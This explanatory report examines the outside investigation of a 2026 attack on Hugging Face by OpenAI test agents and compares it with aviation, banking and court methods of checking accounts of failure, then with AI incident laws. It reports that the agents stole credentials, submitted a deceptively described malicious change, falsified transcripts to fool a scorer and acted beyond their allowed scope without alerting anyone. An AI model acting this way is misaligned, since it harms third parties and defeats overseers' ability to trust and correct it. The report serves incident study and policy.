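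The sample leaves some room for error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97% for 93 successes in 100, and from about 95% to almost 100% for 99. A separate estimate that did not use the messages supports the result. It suggested that 3 to 4% of the agents' activity had vanished when their computing environments restarted.

The test cannot detect conversations held outside the main board, and agents also communicated in other parts of the internal service and through outside websites. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the service. The investigators found this plausible but did not check it carefully. Software did the matching, and if it credited a message to the wrong agent, the data would look more complete than they were.

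OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators found attempts to delete or edit messages but none that succeeded, and they had no transcripts from after 13 July. They consider significant tampering unlikely. A copy made on 13 July, or a digest given to someone outside OpenAI, would have shown whether the board had been altered.

### Checking the times

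The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Without those, the investigators could not work out which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, the method places entry 220, a third of the way between them, at 10:10. That estimate could be badly wrong if the agent spent 25 of those 30 minutes waiting for one slow command.

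To measure the error, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Most of these tests, however, came from stretches where estimating was easy, because known times tend to cluster.

The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' estimates were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between actions of that kind, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. The sample was small, but the check used a record outside the transcripts, so it could have exposed an error that the investigators' own test shared with their method.

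Timing errors of a few minutes do not affect the main sequence of events. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, got files out of one of its servers early on 11 July and were running their own code there by that afternoon. Claims about which agent did something first are less certain. At least three agents appear to have falsified records before the agent whose method later spread, though the investigators say a wrong timestamp is one possible explanation.

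### Records that the agents falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents reasoned about altering transcripts, their aim was always to fool the scorer, never people.

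All the falsified records the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. They found no case in which an agent used a false record to hide something important, but a more skilful falsification would also have been harder to find. Their scan for such records missed some cases they already knew about, including one by PHASEONE10841. Their main reason for thinking they had not missed anything much worse is that they found no intermediate cases. Agents that had learned to falsify records on a large scale would probably have left some half-successful attempts.

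A hash-chained log would not have exposed these entries, because they were false when they were written. Hugging Face's records could serve as a second source for actions on its own systems, but not for what agents did inside OpenAI's.

### An analysis agent that was also under investigation

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents often managed large groups of other agents, and together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

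GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved, while the internal research model accounted for about 95%. The investigators were therefore using a model to judge its own actions and those of a model it had worked closely with. The model's safeguards against hacking at first interfered with the analysis, so the investigators also depended on OpenAI to give them a version without those safeguards.

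The analysis agents made several kinds of mistake. While preparing a chart, one overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. When the investigators asked the agents to find anything interesting in the transcripts, many of the resulting claims did not hold up when checked more closely. A scan for agents that had thought of alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

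These are ordinary errors, and a person with the original data can find them. The investigators were more concerned about the model's tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, which replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* alarming, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

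The second opinion was worse than the first, as one would expect from correlated error. Both reviewers ran on the same model and apparently found the attacker's justification reasonable. The investigators warn that their overall impression of the incident may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive and well organised they were. They checked what they could, but the messages were hard to understand without long passages of context, so they often had to defer to the software.

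The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately deceived them. They caught none lying, but were not confident they would have noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about such cooperation might have made it more inclined to do the same.

Wijk and colleagues answer that an investigation on this scale would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. They also think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they are less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents. Their answer justifies using AI, but not necessarily using only this model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company ran its forensic analysis with GLM 5.2, an openly available model,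 on its own computers so that no attacker data left its systems. OpenAI could in principle have hosted such a model for the investigators. That model had played no part in the attack, though it might have been less capable and would have made mistakes of its own.

### What each organisation could see

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 17,600 recovered attacker actions | Its own alerts, systems and models | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews |
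| Period | 9 to 13 July | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all data from 7 July on |
| Description of the attacker | One autonomous agent | Two models, run as many agents | About 700 agents |
| Explanation of the motive | A search for solutions to the test | A search for material and solutions useful for the test | Mainly a search for clues about the scorer |

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system before anyone had publicly named the operator. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later account, which still describes "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Working from the outside, Hugging Face had rebuilt the attack from logs left on a code sandbox that the agents were using.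 In those logs, hundreds of agents working through shared infrastructure may well have looked like a single attacker.

The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible came from comparing the two companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, named this exchange as his favourite detail. The evidence is strong because each company had found the same credentials without knowing what the other had found.

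The accounts also agree on the end of the attack. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on 13 July, OpenAI dated the last meaningful attack to that day, and the transcripts show agents discovering that their credentials no longer worked. But the attack had weakened before then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the most important organisers. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but do not know what. OpenAI's records of its own computing systems might show the cause.

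Agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems on some matters. The investigators took some technical details of the break-in from Hugging Face and OpenAI, so their report does not independently confirm those details. OpenAI read several drafts of the investigators' report before publishing its own report, which drew on the investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

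The two reports also differ in small ways that nobody has explained. OpenAI's report says an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the outside report says the agent found two working ones. Both could be right if the other twelve did not work, but OpenAI's report adds that the agent had confirmed the associated accounts could write to the platform.

### Answers to the test, or clues about the scorer

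The most important disagreement is about motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to cheat because they believed the platform might host the test's solutions. Hugging Face qualified this with "as far as we were able to infer". Some retellings omitted the qualification. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents "were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets".

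The outside investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. One reason for this conclusion does not depend on the agents' stated motives. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one had confirmed the method against a real flag, so stealing an answer key would have gained them little. But they believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained this way, so they needed to know how to make it look legitimate.

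The other evidence is the agents' reasoning text. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled the reasons each one gave, with more than one label allowed.

| Reason found in the reasoning text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
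| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis agent had to choose one main reason, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records of other attempts in about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels in detail. They also note that the two categories overlap, because an agent might want another agent's records to study the scorer. Hugging Face's explanation therefore looks more incomplete than wrong. The outside account is better supported because it explains why agents continued when they already had their flags. However, the 60% figure comes from the same model whose judgement the investigators had learned to doubt.

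The two explanations suggest different repairs. If agents are seeking answers, a company can keep the answers off any network the agents might reach. If they are reacting to a perceived threat from a scorer, the company can tell them truthfully how it scores them and remove the tasks they cannot complete. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that the hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A counterfactual test could run the same agents with solvable tasks or with an accurate description of the scoring. The test has to use a different model while the main one is inaccessible.

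Only the transcripts, not Hugging Face's logs, could show how the agents responded when they knew they were breaking the rules. They often noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, and one refused to let another send an email that it regarded as manipulative. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, which gives operators a reason not to count on agents to report one another.

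### Was the scope too narrow?

The dates in scope left out much of OpenAI's part in the incident. The company's report describes agents using an improvised message board from May, during training. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual network activity to ExploitGym and discovered another such board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents overloaded the internal service on 4 July, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before agents started the board they used for the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals.

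The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, which they had requested. Otherwise, they had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from the period after 26 June. Their agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The public therefore knows about OpenAI's decision of 27 June only from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for disclosing it, but no outsider was assigned to check whether there were other such decisions.

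The end date also matters because an outside study of the events of 19 July could have shown whether the behaviour was limited to one research model. On that day, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's service. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next model, but had different later training.

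The largest omission is how the main model was trained. OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents during a period when an unintended message board and internet access were available. This suggests that the model may have learned in training to look for such a board. OpenAI could test this by continuing training from an early checkpoint with and without that access and comparing the results. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, but following this up was out of scope.

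CrowdStrike's check on OpenAI's findings does not fill these gaps, because the firm was not organisationally independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist the company's lawyers.

Forlini criticised OpenAI's report for leaving out the exact prompt. The outside report fills part of this gap by explaining that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. This matters for assigning responsibility because it means the agents did not simply misunderstand a vague task.

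Wijk and colleagues say they did not press harder because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and because they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They acknowledge that these concerns affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also think early access was worthwhile even though OpenAI had not finished its own investigation, and that the company set a good precedent by sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

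Their case is reasonable for a first investigation of this kind. If they had demanded to examine OpenAI's management, they might have been given no access, and nobody outside the company would have known about the falsified records or the true number of attackers. But readers cannot tell which passages the investigators softened. The argument also gets weaker each time a company uses it, because a developer that can always withdraw its invitation can keep its own decisions out of scope indefinitely. Airlines do not have this power, since air accident investigators do not need their invitation.

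## How do aviation, banking and the courts check accounts of failure?

An airline cannot choose who investigates its crash or which evidence the investigators see. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The country where the accident happened runs the investigation. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), that country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator, protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody. Other countries with a stake, including the one where the manufacturer assembled the aircraft, appoint representatives and technical advisers.

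The authority sends these countries a draft of its final report. According to AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023), the authority must then either amend the report in response to their comments or attach the comments. A manufacturer's country can therefore have its disagreement published, but it cannot make the authority remove a finding.

The system is weakest when the investigating country is itself under suspicion. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that inquiries can be slow or narrow when a state body operated the aircraft, regulated it or controlled the airspace, and that some never produce a full public report. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) adopted new standards meant to stop conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations.

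### Who controls the wreckage

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Under regulations it adopted in 2017, its investigators can enter an accident site, take possession of wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce evidence or testify. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it.

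The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needs the manufacturer's help to investigate an accident, because few others know the aircraft as well. It therefore names companies, unions and agencies as parties to the investigation, and they lend technical staff who work under the NTSB's direction. Two NTSB guides, *The Party System* (2025) and *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), describe how the work is divided.

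| Stage | What a party such as the manufacturer does | What the NTSB does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Supplies engineers and hands over what they find | Leads each group and controls testing |
| Factual report | Checks it for accuracy | Writes it and publishes it |
| Analysis | Takes no part | Does all of it |
| Probable cause | May propose one, in a public file | Five board members vote on it |
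| Public statements | May give general facts about its product | Releases all information about the investigation |

In an NTSB crash investigation, a manufacturer taking part as a "party" can correct a wrong part number, but it does not help decide whether the part caused the crash. Parties cannot assign lawyers or insurers' representatives to the investigation. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB its findings. By contrast, OpenAI's internal investigation was off limits to the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack.

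While the NTSB was drafting its 2017 regulations, the trade group Airlines for America proposed that airlines read flight recorders remotely and send in the data, arguing that this would be faster and would not put the data at risk. A pilots' union objected that bypassing the NTSB's laboratory would mainly serve the airlines' convenience or finances. The NTSB did not adopt the proposal and said its practice manuals were the right place for such procedures. An AI developer that searches its own logs and passes on the results already works the way the airlines proposed.

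The NTSB can also publish trade secrets and other confidential commercial information if it needs to do so to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of cause. The company gets at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but it cannot block publication.

### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The NTSB investigates accidents to find one or more probable causes and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. Its investigations have no opposing sides and do not determine liability. One reason for leaving liability out is that a mechanic who expects a safety interview to lead to a lawsuit has good reason to keep quiet about a missed inspection, and knowing about that inspection might prevent the next crash. A witness can bring one representative to an interview, but that person is not allowed to argue for the interests of the witness's employer.

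A company can still be held responsible for an accident even though the safety investigation is kept separate from blame. Regulators and other agencies can run their own inquiries, and the NTSB exchanges facts with them, but they take no part in the NTSB's decision on probable cause.

These arrangements depend on parties keeping quiet until the NTSB publishes. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Model X crash near Mountain View, California, because the company had released information the NTSB had not yet checked (ISHN's *Tesla kicked out of NTSB investigation* (2018)). A company's account, if released first, can settle what the public believes about the cause, as the PocketOS agent's confession did within days.

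Manufacturers commenting on the draft of the 2017 regulations complained that the restrictions on sharing information inside their own companies could slow safety improvements. The NTSB responded by allowing company staff to see what they need to fix a hazard. The NTSB also has only about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it investigates some of them in part and relies on parties to the investigation for much of the technical work.

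### Effective challenge in banking

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it. They also withdrew related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026).

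The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who can find a model's faults, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Companies can easily overlook standing when they set up a review of automated incident accounts. An engineer who finds that an account is wrong also needs the authority to withdraw it and reopen the incident.

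To challenge a model, reviewers examine its design and assumptions, monitor it in use, and compare its outputs with what happened, a step the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default and 310 do, the reviewers have to find out whether the economy changed or the model was wrong from the start.

A company can check an incident account in a similar way, by watching whether the failure returns after engineers remove the cause given in the account. This takes little work but comes late, because the failure has to happen again first.

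Effective challenge is cheaper than an NTSB investigation because the bank's own staff can do it and can concentrate on the most important models. It is also less independent, because the reviewers usually have the same employer as the people who built the model. The guidance states that rigour matters more to the quality of a validation than the bank's organisational structure. That position is reasonable when the evidence is a default rate that anyone in the bank can recalculate, but less reassuring when the finding might embarrass the managers who decide the reviewers' pay.

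Banks also buy models from vendors that keep the code and data secret. Under the guidance, banks should still understand how such a model works and track its results. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them new and quickly changing. A bank that uses a language model to explain an outage therefore has to work out its own checks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticised this gap. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask the industry for information about these systems.

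### The Post Office and Horizon

A court checks an account of events by letting the other side challenge it. This works only if the other side can get the evidence, as the prosecutions of British subpostmasters showed. Subpostmasters run local Post Office branches. From 1999, the Post Office gave them an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu maintained. When Horizon recorded more money than a branch held, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters.

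A shortfall can have several causes. Suppose a customer hands over £1,500 to send abroad and Horizon records the payment twice. Its records then show that the till should hold £3,000, so the branch appears to have lost £1,500 that it never received. Horizon's figure can be wrong, and a prosecutor who calls the shortfall theft is adding a cause and a motive that the figure does not contain.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section, as the Post Office had argued it should. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice. Critics quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes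 flaws in computer evidence law* attribute the change to the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

A subpostmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence of faults. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that subpostmasters could not see and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. It also reports that the Post Office obtained more than 700 convictions. The Law Gazette counts more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, which probably includes cases that other authorities brought.

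Even very reliable software can mislead a prosecutor who looks only at shortfalls. If 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, there will be 12 false shortfalls a year. If subpostmasters steal from the till in 24 other cases, a third of all the shortfalls are false, even though the software got 99.99% of the accounts right. Similarly, when a monitor searches millions of transcripts for misconduct and flags a few dozen, many of those can be false alarms even if the monitor is rarely wrong.

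### What the High Court found

More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and the High Court ruled on the software in December 2019 in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The judge found numerous bugs, errors and defects, which an appendix lists with the years in which they occurred. The internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2019) acknowledged that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point", apart from a finding that the then-current version was relatively robust.

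One dispute was over whether Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said he had done it. Fujitsu's witnesses said it was impossible, and the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, wrote that he had "established" that subpostmasters would have seen such changes. Fujitsu's witnesses admitted before the trial that Roll was right, but Worden did not withdraw his opinion. The High Court called this an especially serious failure of impartiality and preferred the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne.

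Worden was formally independent, as an outside expert with a duty to the court, but he had accepted one side's version of the facts and built his analysis on it. An analysis agent does something similar when it adopts the reasoning of the agent it is studying. Adding a second reviewer helps only if that reviewer tests the version of events that the first one assumed.

The judge also rejected Worden's claim that subpostmasters' checks of their own accounts were one of Horizon's safeguards. Coyne had pointed out that people can find an error this way only if they already suspect one and know which record to trust. Worden also argued that the Post Office's process for correcting accounts worked well because 77% of disputed corrections involving the bank Santander had been upheld. The judge replied that this left nearly one in four that the Post Office should never have issued, and that the process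 needed to be well above 90% accurate. The Post Office's witnesses said that it had not kept the data needed to assess the process as a whole.

A court can expose a false account thoroughly because it can question experts under oath and order documents to be disclosed. But the judgment came almost 20 years after the first Horizon prosecutions, and only because the claimants had managed to bring a large, expensive case. Courts began overturning convictions in December 2020, a year after the judgment, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

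### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly in January 2025, and the consultation closed that April. The main argument for caution in the ministry's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* is that prosecutors use digital evidence in a large share of cases, and having to prove that every device worked could slow them down. The ministry also suggested treating ordinary digital records, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software itself generates. It attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not prevent.

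That last point is only partly convincing. A dishonest prosecutor can hide evidence under any rule, but section 69 would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon was working before relying on it. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to say whether the system was working.

On 10 March 2026, the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have avoided much of the extra work by requiring prosecutors to prove that computer evidence was reliable only when there was a real dispute. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the evidence could be admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Ministers appear to have preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, but Lord Beamish objected that this would leave the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament).

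The bill became the UK's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* on 8 May, but the presumption probably still stands. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. Until then, a court could in principle assume at the outset that the software behind an automated reconstruction was working correctly. The presumption suits language models particularly poorly, because they can work exactly as their makers intended and still write a false account.

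### Crash data that Tesla did not produce

Lawsuits can also uncover records that a company has failed to provide. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, concerned a fatal crash in 2019 in which the driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert working for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla then found a copy on its servers and denied that it had deliberately hidden the data. The jury held the company partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

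The plaintiffs could check Tesla's statement because the computer was in the wrecked car, not on Tesla's premises. A customer whose AI agent has caused damage usually has no equivalent device to examine, because the model and its logs are on the developer's or cloud provider's machines.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Someone investigating an AI incident may be unable to obtain the equivalent of the wreckage. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack before outsiders arrived. Models are in one respect easier to preserve than aircraft, because a developer can store an exact copy and keep using the original. Handing over the copy is difficult, because the weights are valuable to thieves and running a large model takes specialised computers and the developer's own scaffolding. The closest workable equivalent to NTSB custody may be a sealed copy on the developer's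 premises that nobody can run or delete without the investigator's consent.

The cause of an AI incident may also lie in the model's training, months earlier. Air crashes can have early causes too, and the NTSB can examine records of any age, including maintenance and crew training records. An investigator of AI incidents could have the same legal power, but would find it harder to draw conclusions from the records. A metallurgist can often tell from a broken part whether it failed through fatigue or overload, whereas Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5's training and still could not find a single root cause. The NTSB's practice allows for such uncertainty, since it reports "probable" causes and may name several.

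Expertise is scarce too. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. Aviation investigators have the same problem with engine designers, so they use the designers' knowledge to establish facts but keep them out of the analysis. This approach requires independent experts who can do the analysis. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on Mythos 5 show that a government can employ such experts, though probably not yet in large numbers.

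AI incidents can also cross borders with no agreement on who should investigate. When OpenAI's agents reached bushfire data on a New South Wales government site, the harm was in Australia, but the developer and its records were in the United States. Under Annex 13's rules, Australia would lead the investigation and the United States would take part as the country of manufacture, but no treaty gives Australia that role for an AI system.

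### Should there be a standing AI investigation body?

A permanent body with legal powers would remove the developer's control over whether an investigation happens and what it covers. Wijk and colleagues held back partly because METR needs good relations with AI companies, and an investigator with subpoena power would largely avoid that concern. Such a body could also compare incidents across companies. One contractor, Irregular, built the environments for all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents, and if another developer had used similar environments, both companies might have missed the connection. Engineers might also speak more openly to a body that does not assign blame.

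At the NTSB's ratio of staff to cases, an independent investigative body would need 3,200 investigators to handle 20,000 AI incidents a year. But most of the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported had caused no known harm, so the body could leave those to the companies and investigate a few dozen serious ones. Whether it learned of the serious ones would depend on what the law requires developers to report.

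The objection about weak science is harder to answer, because an official finding carries authority even when the evidence is thin. Courts, journalists and insurers might treat a probable cause as settled. If the body had reported on Anthropic's incidents in July 2026, it might well have endorsed the company's first diagnosis, which later experiments partly overturned. The body could reduce this risk by publishing its evidence and reopening cases, but a correction rarely gets as much attention as the original finding.

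A government body would also have conflicts of interest, because governments use AI systems and want domestic companies to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, investigated an incident made possible by its own decision to allow internet access. ICAO's new standards deal with the same problem in aviation. An AI body would need a rule for passing such cases to another country or an outside panel.

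If the law compelled developers to provide evidence, they might also keep fewer records or cooperate only as far as the law demands. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts voluntarily, and a company that expected a subpoena might have left that decision to its lawyers. The NTSB limits this effect by protecting some safety information that companies volunteer. For an AI body, a duty on developers to keep specified records would matter more than such protection, because a subpoena cannot recover a log that the developer never made.

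On balance, there is a stronger case for giving a public body power over evidence than for having it rule on causes. The body would not need a theory of how training shapes behaviour to order an organisation to preserve the model version, its logs and copies of the affected servers. If the science improves, investigators can return to a preserved model years later.

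## What do AI laws and voluntary commitments require after an incident?

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York do not require anyone independent to test a company's explanation of an incident. Some make the company investigate, and some let an authority examine its system or records, but a company can usually comply by supplying its own account.

The table shows, for four sets of rules, whether the organisation must investigate, whether it must preserve evidence, whether an authority may examine the system or its records, and whether anyone independent must test the reconstruction. The EU's AI Act treats "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, separately from the most powerful general-purpose models. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures of every kind at financial companies. California's SB 53 covers developers of the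 largest AI models.

| Rules | Apply from | Investigate? | Preserve evidence? | Authority may examine? | Independent test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | Logs for at least six months; limits on altering the system | Yes | No |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Must document and report; a voluntary code adds root cause analysis | Five years for incident records, under the code | Yes, including the model | No, but the European Commission may appoint experts |
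| DORA | 17 January 2025 | Yes, including root causes | Records of all incidents | Yes, including on site | No |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | The act creates no power to inspect | No |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Serious incidents are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* gives shorter limits of ten days after a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

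These deadlines leave little time for experiments. Anthropic reached its revised diagnosis nearly seven weeks after starting its review in July 2026, so a report filed on day 15 would have contained the explanation it later partly withdrew. Article 73 allows for this by letting a provider file an incomplete report first. It sets no deadline for the complete report, so a provider can use the extra time to test its explanation or simply to delay.

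After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The full text at ai-act-law.eu also prohibits the provider from altering the system during the investigation "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before telling the authorities.

Suppose a recruitment tool starts rejecting nearly every applicant over 50. If the provider copies the tool and reruns old applications without the dates of birth, the original stays intact. But if it retrains the live model and overwrites the old version, nobody can rerun the rejected applications on the model that rejected them. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must tell the authority before overwriting the model, but it doesn't need permission. This probably applies even if the retraining is an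 urgent repair, because the same paragraph of Article 73 counts corrective action as part of the investigation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is six times as long as Anthropic stored inputs and outputs by default in 2025. Article 12 describes the purposes of the logs in general terms, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, and does not expressly require companies to keep an agent's chain of thought or the state of its tools before a run.

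An authority can request these logs under Article 21. Under Article 74, it can examine the system's documentation and training data and, if other ways of checking have proved insufficient, its source code. The authority therefore has the legal means to test a provider's account, but it can also file the report and take no further action. Article 73 does not specify a method of investigation. A provider could have a language model read the logs and write up the root cause, and the authority would have to decide whether that counted as the "necessary" investigation.

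Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules defining those systems have not taken effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's date of application, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk requirements a few days before that date, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the act, so its own date may formally stand.

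### General-purpose models

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidelines on Article 73 exclude serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, which Article 55 covers instead. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as it did for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

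Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis in their incident reports. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention root causes. Under the code, the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories then update it at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

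This timetable suits an investigation better than a single deadline because it allows for changes to the account. Signatories to the code also commit to keeping the information they gather about an incident for at least five years, but not explicitly to keeping a runnable copy of the model. A regulator who doubts a root cause analysis in year three may therefore have the complete file but no way to rerun the incident.

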